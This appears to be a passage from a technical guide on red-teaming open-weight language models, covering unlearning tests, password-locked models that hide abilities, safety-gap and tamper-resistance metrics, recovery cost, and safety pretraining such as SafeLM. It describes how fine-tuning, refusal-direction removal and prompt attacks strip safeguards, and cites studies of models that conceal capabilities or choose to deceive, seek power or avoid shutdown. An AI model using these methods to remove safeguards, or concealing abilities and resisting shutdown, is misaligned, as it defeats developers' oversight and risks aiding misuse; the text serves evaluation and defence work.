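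Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter test. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the rest. The facts had to be independent, so that learning one gave no help in guessing another. For example, they used the years of major twentieth-century events, since learning the year of one event doesn't help a model guess whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the model starts answering questions about the untaught facts correctly, the answers must have been in its weights.

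The experiments applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, mostly to remove information learned in pretraining. Each run of the attack then fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. In those cases, unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge instead of removing it.

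To check that the training didn't teach the answers by accident, they made up random birthdays for invented people and ran the same procedure on a model that had never seen them. The model scored at most 31.2%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. Without such a control, a reader couldn't rule out that the training and test facts overlapped. This happened in the RepNoise study, where 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it.

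Testing unlearning on facts planted by fine-tuning is convenient, but it can make unlearning look much more effective than it is. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the made-up birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods seemed to remove them fairly well, with less than 35% recovered. The same two methods had failed on facts from pretraining.

The held-out-facts test can't prove that knowledge is gone. If the facts remained in different parts of the model's weights, recovering some might not bring back the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which a tester can't easily divide into independent pieces. For skills, the team has to rely more on unrelated data and on comparisons with a model that never had the skill.

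### Checking the testers with a hidden ability

A team can measure how well it finds hidden abilities by practising on a model known to have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well at a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The tasks were harmless, including programming, mathematics and multiple-choice exams.

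Fine-tuning on good examples usually recovered the ability. For tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of it, while the multiple-choice exam needed a few hundred. Examples from one subject often unlocked ability in others too. Poor examples worked less well, no matter how many were used. Models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than the weaker model but often remained well short of their real ability. This is a serious problem when a model is better at a task than the people or older models that supply the examples.

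When no good examples were available, Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead. This often worked if the locked model sometimes succeeded on its own, but it worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model performed so poorly that it rarely gave a correct answer to reward. A team that relies on rewards alone could therefore miss a hidden ability completely.

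Before a real test, an evaluator could lock a harmless ability in a copy of the model and ask the testers to recover it. If they can't, their failure to find a dangerous ability in the real test would mean little. Recovering it is reassuring but not conclusive, because a lock added by fine-tuning may be easier to break than other kinds of concealment. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tried to hide facts more selectively, by suppressing a model's knowledge of some birthdays but not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and their test raised it back to 83%.

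### Handling the modified models safely

A successful test can produce the model that the developer is trying to keep from people who would misuse it, but most of the preparation doesn't require taking that risk. Testers can check their software, search and controls with birthdays, historical dates or school mathematics. They can then use WMDP, which has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Training on dangerous material is justified only if testers can't learn what they need from harmless substitutes and they work with specialists who can judge what the data might teach.

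The modified weights need at least as much protection as an unreleased model. The testing team should keep them on offline machines, limit access to a short list of people, record every copy and set a date for deletion. LoRA files need the same care because they are small and easy to share.

Researchers disagree about how much to publish. Deeb and Roger recommend releasing code and unlearned models so that others can check the defence. *TamperBench* is a public toolkit. Qi and colleagues published their code after the inventors of TAR and RepNoise confirmed that it reproduced the methods correctly. Lermen and colleagues kept their code private.

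Publishing every detail of a test carries little risk when the experiment concerns harmless facts, or a small research model whose undefended original is already public. With a powerful new model, though, the details of the best attack could save a hostile reader weeks of work. In that case the team can publish the kinds of attack, the budget, the number of runs, the controls and the results, but it should share the training data, the successful settings and the modified weights only with people who need them to verify the result or fix the model.

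## Measuring what fine-tuning recovers

A model fine-tuned to answer every harmful request can still be of little use to an attacker, because its answers may be wrong. After fine-tuning, the red team therefore needs to measure how often the model complies, how much it knows about the dangerous subject, and how well it still does ordinary tasks.

### Why the refusal rate is not enough

Suppose fine-tuning cuts two models' refusal rates from 95% to 5%. On a multiple-choice exam about the dangerous subject, with four options per question, one model scores 30%, barely better than guessing, and the other scores 80%. Only the second model would be much use to an attacker, even though both refuse equally often.

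A refusal rate can also reflect a hosting company's software more than the model. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how far models help with hacking, separated refusals written by the model from those caused by a provider's filter or by a switch to another model. Filters and switches caused 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals (99.5%) recorded for closed models. All ten refusals recorded for the open-weight model MiMo V2.6 Pro came from its hosting company's filter, which isn't part of the weights.

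When a model does badly on a dangerous-knowledge test, the evaluator has to find out whether the model refused or didn't know. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model, gives both the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions the model answered for one of its tests. This accuracy is still an imperfect measure, because a model might refuse the hard questions and answer the easy ones.

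Getting past a model's refusals sometimes makes its answers worse, as *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found for many jailbreak prompts. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this loss shrinks as models become more capable, so evaluators need to measure the loss rather than rely on it as a safeguard.

### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues combine compliance and knowledge in one number. If A is a model's accuracy on a dangerous-knowledge test and C is the share of dangerous requests with which it complies, its effective dangerous capability is A × C. The safety gap is the change in that product when someone removes the safeguards:

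gap = (A<sub>after</sub> × C<sub>after</sub>) − (A<sub>before</sub> × C<sub>before</sub>).

For example, a hypothetical model scores 70% on the test and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After fine-tuning, it scores 68% and complies with 95%, which gives 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The gap is 0.611, even though the test score fell slightly.

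The toolkit measures A with WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose biology part is called WMDP-Bio. It counts the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal can't lower the score. To measure C, it sends the model open-ended dangerous requests, including 283 about biology, and an automatic grader judges the replies. It also asks 100 harmless trivia questions to check whether the model still gives good answers.

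Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The table shows the results of fine-tuning them on 51 harmful examples. Each capability score is the product of the published accuracy and compliance rates for biology. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the scores beside them because those scores are rounded.

| Model | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap | Trivia quality before and after |
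|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 80%, 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 89%, 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 93%, 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 97%, 84% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 97%, 92% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 | 69%, 55% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 87%, 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 93%, 88% |
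| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 95%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 97%, 89% |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. This is true overall, mainly because larger models answer more accurately. Biology accuracy rose from 57% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But the gap is smaller for Llama 3.3 70B than for the 8B model, because the 70B model complied with 18% of the biology requests before any attack. The smallest Qwen has a negative gap because it already complied with 74%, and fine-tuning made its answers worse.

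A small gap can therefore mean that the safeguards survived the attack or that the model hardly had any to begin with. Evaluators should always report the score after the attack alongside the gap, since that score is closer to what an attacker would get.

The trivia results show why general ability should be tested separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% on the biology exam both before and after fine-tuning, but its trivia score fell from 93% to 70%. Deleting the refusal direction, the method of Arditi and colleagues, left the same model's trivia score at 92% and raised its compliance to 98%, compared with 73% after fine-tuning. A team that only fine-tuned on the 51 examples would have underestimated the danger.

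Fine-tuning the model on 1,000 examples with only safe answers raised its compliance from 0% to 86%, even though many of those examples were refusals of harmful requests.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless exam. If the model is less accurate on dangerous requests, the product is too high, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Lucky guesses also inflate the product. A model that knows no biology but complies with every request would score about 0.25, more than Llama 3.3 70B scored with its safeguards on. Replacing the accuracy A with (A − 0.25)/0.75 would correct for guessing on a four-choice exam.

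For hacking, evaluators can measure success directly instead of calculating the product, because software can check whether an attack on a test system worked. *CyberDualEval* measures the share of risky tasks that a model verifiably completes, so refusals and failed attempts both count as zero. A similar public test for biological weapons would need an answer key that nobody should publish.

### The area under the curve

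The safety gap compares a model at two moments. In Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, the score covers the whole fine-tuning run instead. At each step t, the tamper resistance score is Safety(t) × Capability(t). Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under that curve over a run of T steps:

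TRI = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

Multiplying prevents a defence from getting credit for making a model useless. Measuring during fine-tuning, and not only at the end, shows that a model whose safeguard lasts 400 steps resists better than one whose safeguard fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state.

The next table follows two invented models through 500 steps.

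| Step | Model A: safety × capability | Model B: safety × capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| 250 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 |

Model A's area is 500 × 0.30 = 150. Model B's area, with its points joined by straight lines, is 250 × 0.36 + 250 × 0.24 = 150. Dividing each area by the 500 steps gives an average of 0.30. But model A is mediocre and never gets beyond guessing at biology, while model B is better and ends up answering 70% of the biology questions correctly. An attacker can choose the best moment to stop, so they would keep the last version of model B, and the average over the run is irrelevant to them.

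Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Their scores appear to be divided by the length of the run in the same way. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without any special defence, came first with 0.358. Llama 3 8B with TAR, a defence that Tamirisa and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning, came last with about 0.15. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144. Guessing would give a safety of 0.75 and a capability of roughly 0.25, so the TAR model was probably failing to produce usable answers.

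Phi-3-Mini's first place is harder to interpret. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data made it robust. But any model with good general scores and middling biology scores does well on this measure, even if it has no safeguard. Small differences in score aren't reliable either. A Llama model with the LAT defence scored 0.321, only 0.005 more than an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, and changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

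### Recovery cost in steps, tokens and money

The safety gap and the integral both measure the result of a fixed attack. Recovery cost, defined earlier, is the minimum resources an attack needs to reach a fixed result. It is the better measure for a claim about what an attacker with limited resources can do, but it depends heavily on the unit used.

Training steps are the most common unit and the easiest to misread, because a step can use any amount of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied models pretrained without certain biology texts and attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), 350 steps were enough to restore the biology knowledge of a much smaller model. The 10,000-step attack used about 29 times as many steps but only about 3.3 times as many tokens of biology text (305 million against 92 million), because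 each step of the shorter attack used far more text.

A defence often looks weaker when the cost of undoing it is given in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs cost about $50. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins until they did as well as unfiltered ones. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations), or 12 to 20 hours on one high-end GPU. At $4 an hour, that is $47 to $79.

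Maiwald and colleagues report the amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery as a range because they tested only at intervals, and recovery happened somewhere between two tests. Their two smallest models had already recovered by the first test, so for those they could give only an upper limit.

A dollar figure goes out of date when rental prices change, so an evaluator should also publish the number of operations and say what the dollar figure leaves out. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding suitable data, which is reasonable for protein sequences in public databases but could be badly wrong for a subject where good data is scarce.

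Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, express the attacker's training compute as a share of pretraining compute, and find that larger models need a smaller share. The total compute an attacker needs can still rise with model size. For example, half a per cent of a budget of 1,000 is five times one per cent of a budget of 100.

### How the threshold and the test change the ranking

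Shilov and colleagues compared ways of removing biology knowledge by counting the fine-tuning steps until a model's loss on biology text (its error in predicting that text) fell to that of an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, took 50 steps. A model trained without biology articles took 325, and one trained without articles on biology or related subjects took 350. Their own method, which confines biology knowledge to a small group of weights and then deletes those weights, also took 350.

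The new method and the stricter filter tie when the threshold is full recovery. But for the first 150 steps, the model trained with the new method was worse at biology, so a threshold set at partial recovery could have put the new method ahead with the same models.

Changing the test can matter as much. Maiwald and colleagues also measured how well their 3-billion-weight model predicted the effects of mutations. By that test, recovery took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, at most about half the compute it took when measured by loss. Someone who wants the model for a specific task may not need to restore everything that the loss measures.

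Loss can also separate methods that look alike on an exam. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining data, either as whole documents or token by token. Their largest token-filtered model did no better on medical-text loss than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Yet models from both methods scored close to guessing on two medical exams, so the exams couldn't distinguish the methods. Rathi and Radford also warn that loss favours one version of their method, because that version acts directly on the loss during training.

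The format of the questions can change which safeguard ranks higher. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking suppressed biology scores slightly more than data filtering when the prompt showed all four answers together, but slightly less when the test measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

The team should choose its main test and threshold before the first run and publish the full curve of score against cost, so readers can see whether a different threshold would have changed the conclusion.

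### Reporting uncertainty from a few runs

The number of questions limits how precisely a team can measure even a single model. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. *TamperTest* used 100 questions for each of its tests.

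Small differences in scores should be interpreted with care. *Deep Ignorance* compared a strong and a weak data filter. The model with the strong filter scored lower on all of WMDP-Bio (39.9% against 41.2%) but higher on a subset of 868 harder-to-guess questions (34.7% against 33.9%). The difference on the subset is seven questions, which is too few to rank the filters.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case where a model fails all 30 dangerous tasks in a test, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, as though the team could be certain that the model would never succeed. But a model that succeeds 9% of the time would fail all 30 about once in 17 tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, that avoid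 this mistake.

Testing a model on more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Suppose a team runs an attack three times and gets scores of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.70. The mean is 0.60 and the standard error is 0.053. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.83. The team should report all three scores, because an interval this wide is not very informative by itself. For a worst-case claim, the 0.70 matters most, once the team has confirmed it on new questions.

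Reports also need to state what the team repeated. The developer of Beam ran every automated benchmark three times, which captures the randomness in a model's answers but not in fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating the score each time. These intervals don't show what a second fine-tuning run would have produced. Maiwald and colleagues could pretrain each model only once, and say that this reduces their confidence in the differences between model sizes.

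A team with more data can estimate how much each source of variation contributes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that do this and also estimate each question's difficulty. For a small red team, a plain list of runs, questions and scores is probably more useful than a sophisticated analysis of three data points. Most question-and-answer tests lacked even simple error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* appeared in 2024.

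### What a multiple-choice score says about harm

A model can score well above the 25% guessing rate on WMDP-Bio without reading the questions. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that saw only the answer choices scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right this way, almost a third of the test. An unfiltered model scored 73% on those questions and 43% on the rest.

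If a model's score rises from 30% to 45% after a fine-tuning attack, the model may have learned some biology, or it may have learned to spot the answer that looks right. *Deep Ignorance* suggests the second explanation for one of its attacks, which worked on multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to judge each answer separately. A team can check by removing guessable questions and by asking for answers without showing the choices.

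Formatting can make scores too low. Beam had to strip a stray dollar sign from answers before marking them, to avoid underestimating what models could do.

Even a perfect exam would test only part of what an attacker needs. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and *Deep Ignorance* notes that causing harm may also require a model to use tools or interpret images. Causing harm also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, which no exam measures. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk. Nobody knows, for instance, how much more dangerous a model becomes when its WMDP-Bio score rises from 50% to 60%.

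A low score is stronger evidence than a high one. If a model still can't answer basic questions about a subject after a serious attack, and the team has ruled out formatting errors and general damage to the model, it is unlikely to give good help with that subject without outside material. A high score means only that the team should run harder tests, such as long tasks graded by experts or studies comparing people working with and without the model.

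## Testing models taught safe behaviour during pretraining

Because fine-tuning undoes refusal training so easily, some researchers have tried to teach safe behaviour during pretraining instead. The best-studied of the resulting models is SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter open-weight model that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) presented in *Safety Pretraining*. Its refusals weaken less than ordinary ones after fine-tuning on harmless data, but in the published tests, fine-tuning on harmful examples removed them.

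### How Maini and colleagues built SafeLM

The team first scored web text for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5. Two automatic classifiers rated each passage, and the team kept the higher score because it would rather flag some harmless text than miss harmful text.

Another language model then rewrote the passages that scored from 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Passages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. The team also turned these dialogues into articles about the ethical issues they raise, and it calls these articles moral education.

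Finally, the team inserted a special token, called a warning tag, at random points in harmful passages until it made up about 5% of their length. Safe passages never contained the tag, so the model learned to predict it only near harmful text.

SafeBeam, a decoding method (a procedure for choosing the model's next tokens), uses this. It generates several candidate replies in parallel. At each step it checks how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, drops the half with the highest tag probabilities, and continues with the most probable of the remaining replies. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%, SafeBeam drops the last two, even if one of them is the most probable reply.

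### Results at each stage of training

To test the base models, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of passages and checked how each model finished them. The attack success rate was 44% with standard pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining.

All the models then went through nearly the same instruction training, which included refusal training. Afterwards they looked about equally safe. Maini and colleagues describe the attack success rates as near zero, though the standard model's rate was probably closer to 10%, since they also write that it nearly quadrupled in the next step. Even so, a red team that stopped testing at this point would have seen little benefit from safety pretraining.

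The differences reappeared when the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8 |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
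| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8 |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. A five-point difference between two pretrained models could also be partly luck.

The tags brought the largest drop, about 12 points, though the order in which the team added the ingredients may have affected how much each seemed to contribute. When the team added the tags only during instruction training, the rate after maths fine-tuning was about 30%, almost four times as high. This is good evidence that learning the tags early makes them harder to forget by accident.

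Safety pretraining had little effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 42.9% for the one trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education. But both models were weak, and the safer one scored 28.8% on the MMLU exam, barely above guessing. These experiments therefore show whether a model is willing to help with something harmful, but not how useful its help would be.

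### Whether the 8% depends on special decoding

A customer might fine-tune a model on maths problems, so the GSM8K test is relevant to accidental damage. It doesn't represent an attacker, and it covers only one harmless dataset. The earlier experiments with Llama models showed that other harmless data can do much more damage.

SafeBeam, like a content filter, is separate from the weights, so someone who holds the weights can also skip it. The 8% result might depend on SafeBeam, but the 20.0% result can't, because that model had never seen the tag. When Maini and colleagues discuss what the tags contributed, they credit tagging during pretraining and don't mention which decoding method they used. However, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Safe Data* that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam.

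For an open-weight release, 20.0% is the safer figure to quote until someone confirms the 8% with ordinary decoding. A company that hosts the model and always uses SafeBeam could reasonably rely on the 8% figure, as long as its customers fine-tune only on data like GSM8K.

### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper mainly about data filtering, has an appendix that tests two of Maini and colleagues' models against attacks, a baseline and what the paper calls a filtered model. The fine-tuning attacks used 3,900 harmful examples and 1,218 weight updates. GPT-4o then graded replies to 250 other harmful requests from the same collection, giving higher scores for more convincing compliance.

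| Attack | Baseline | "Filtered" model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prompt with examples of harmful answers | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Automated prompt search | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Changes to activations | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.54 | 0.57 |

After either kind of fine-tuning, the two models were about equally harmful. The automated prompt search and the changes to activations both left the baseline less harmful than it was with no attack, so they were probably bad attacks, and their low scores aren't reassuring.

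The second model, labelled "filtered", had most of the SafeLM recipe, since the name of the file linked in the appendix includes rewritten text, refusals and tags as well as filtering. The baseline's file name suggests that the baseline had already gone through the maths fine-tuning, which would explain why it complied with some requests before any attack. If so, the comparison favoured the safety-pretrained model from the start, yet that model did no better than the baseline.

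The two models did differ once the researchers added circuit breaking, which scrambles activations that lead to harmful answers. Full fine-tuning then raised the baseline to 0.51 and the safety-pretrained model to only 0.38. Averaged over all the combinations of defences, the safety-pretrained models were slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but with another added defence the safety-pretrained model did worse than the baseline.

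Li and colleagues got a similar result in their own test. They fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful answers and found that it then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, much like a model with standard pretraining. With SafeBeam switched on, the rate was still above 60%. The test was milder than a real attack would be, because the researchers mixed 30 examples from each model's original instruction training into the attack data to help preserve its refusals.

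*Deep Ignorance* suggests why filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data resists fine-tuning much better than this. A model needs many precise facts to give useful scientific help, and it can learn them only from a small part of its training text. Complying with a harmful request takes only a different style of response, which a model can learn from a few examples. The authors present this as speculation, but it fits how SafeLM works. Its rewritten training text keeps the facts by design, so an attacker only has to train the model to comply.

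*Deep Ignorance* warns against assuming that results for such small models apply to large ones. It also reports only the scores at the end of long fine-tuning runs. A test that measures only the score after 1,218 updates could miss a safeguard that lasted for 100. Such a safeguard would be a real improvement, since Llama 2 lost most of its refusals within six updates in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

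### Attacks that need no training

Safety pretraining also failed against some attacks that don't change the model's weights. In the *Deep Ignorance* test, putting examples of harmful answers in the prompt worked better on the safety-pretrained model than on the baseline. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM was highly vulnerable when they wrote the first words of a harmful reply for it or used automated search to find a prompt that got past its refusals.

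*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested two attacks on three models, including the instruction-tuned SafeLM. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with a reply that the researchers had started for the models to continue. The other removed the models' internal refusal signal. The paper reports substantial increases in harmful responses.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It tested six models from successive stages of the SafeLM recipe on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after removing each model's refusal signal. The model with rewritten text alone refused harmful requests most often beforehand but lost many of those refusals. The one with the full recipe still refused most harmful requests, and its refusal rate changed least. Agnihotri and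 colleagues suggest that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal through the model, so that removing one direction doesn't eliminate it.

The attack behind this result may not have been very strong, since it used identical settings for every model and had no effect on Qwen3, an ordinary open-weight model. Fifty harmful requests are also too few to establish small differences, and one of the researchers had helped to build SafeLM. Since the workshop paper reports success with the same general kind of attack, a developer shouldn't claim that SafeLM resists it.

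### When to introduce the safety material

SafeLM's developers used their safety material from the beginning of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether starting later would be better. The team, which overlaps with SafeLM's, pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the material at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

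The best time to start teaching safe behaviour during pretraining depended on the decoding method. With ordinary decoding, starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest base and instruction-tuned models, and starting at about 20% worked best after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe, which supports Maini and colleagues' earlier finding. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best at all three stages.

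Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes a long time to build. For ordinary decoding, it may help if the model learns general language and facts first. They haven't tested either explanation directly. A later start also means the model sees less safety material in total, so the study doesn't completely separate timing from quantity. But the models that saw the most safety material weren't always the safest, so quantity can't fully explain the results.

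An evaluator should therefore use the decoding method that people will use in practice. A developer who compared these models with SafeBeam would choose the one whose safety training started earliest, and might release weights that are less safe than an alternative under ordinary decoding. The study tested harmless fine-tuning and adversarial prompts, but not fine-tuning on harmful examples, so it doesn't show which starting time would slow an attacker who fine-tunes the model that way.

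### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues argue that making the pretraining text safe can't be enough, because a model can infer harmful answers from harmless statements. To test this, they invented a world of drugs and their effects, and controlled every sentence written about it. They counted a statement that a drug causes heart failure as harmless, since a patient might need to know it, but counted telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure as harmful.

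The researchers removed every harmful statement from the pretraining text. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions, presumably by reversing the facts it had learned. The rate was higher, at 62.0%, when the researchers instead rewrote the harmful statements as warnings. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero but also cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

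Their alternative, safety reflection pretraining, adds a short verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels the passage as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence, and an unsafe verdict ends the text. The model learns to write these verdicts as it generates text and to stop after an unsafe one. An ordinary refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, but a model that repeatedly checks its output can still stop halfway through a harmful answer. In the invented world, this method cut the rate after fine-tuning to 2.2% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

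Li and colleagues then pretrained a 1.7-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens of real web text with verdicts. They first tested it as if a company were selling fine-tuning as a service. The company would add 30 of its own training examples to each customer's data and make every reply begin with a verdict. The table shows what happened when they removed both controls, as anyone with the weights could.

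| Fine-tuning data | Attack success with the company's controls (%) | Attack success without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 20.75 |
| Harmful | 7 | 79.5 |

The same model could support a strong safety claim for a hosted service and almost none for an open-weight release. Li and colleagues state that the method fails in the open-weight setting. They also added a short hint to each verdict about how one passage leads to the next, which helped against prompt attacks but not against open-weight fine-tuning.

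Pretraining made the habit more durable while the company kept control. Fine-tuning on harmful data quickly erased verdicts taught only after pretraining, but those taught in both stages lasted longer. Models with verdicts in pretraining also caught 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for those without, but raised slightly more false alarms. The advantage against prompt attacks held in models from 135 million to 4 billion weights, but the researchers didn't report fine-tuning attacks across that range.

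### Larger models and another kind of safe behaviour

The largest models pretrained for safe behaviour in these studies have 6.9 billion weights and come from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, tests whether a model will choose to deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down, and whether this depends on the text about AI in its training data. It isn't about refusing harmful requests from users.

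The researchers wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice. They added synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, making up about 1% of it. This cut the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9% on scenarios that the added documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on those they didn't. Removing most discussion of AI from the data had a smaller effect, cutting the share on the first group of scenarios from 45% to 31%. The added documents also lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

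The effect lasted through a lot of further training. All the models had the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse replies. When the system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted through further harmless fine-tuning.

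In a harder test, Tice and colleagues found that their pretraining method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

The documents also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of base training. Before post-training, these models changed more than models trained on the documents throughout. A developer can therefore improve an existing base model without retraining it from scratch, but the result also suggests that a relatively small amount of text could push the model the other way. Adding stories about badly behaved AI late in training did make ordinary models worse, though the researchers don't report trying this on a model that had already learned the good behaviour.

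These results come from models choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent with tools. The researchers also had the budget for only one pretraining run of each kind. Leading companies do more extensive post-training than the researchers did, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through it.

### A more informative test

The published tests don't show how much more fine-tuning an attacker needs to restore harmful behaviour when a model has had safety pretraining. To find out, a red team needs two models that differ only in their pretraining data and have had the same training since. It should attack both by fine-tuning and measure how harmful their outputs are under ordinary decoding at regular intervals, starting with the first few updates.

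The attacks should be at least as varied as those in *TamperBench*, which tested 21 models, none of them safety-pretrained. The team should search for the best attack settings separately for each twin, because settings that happen to suit the ordinary model could make the safety-pretrained one look more resistant than it is. The test should also include prompts with harmful examples, which damaged the safety-pretrained model in *Deep Ignorance* more than any fine-tuning did.

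Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours for each pretraining run, which would cost about $80,000 at $4 per GPU-hour. But they have published their matched models, and versions of SafeLM from different stages of its recipe are also public, so an outside team could run the attacks without pretraining anything.

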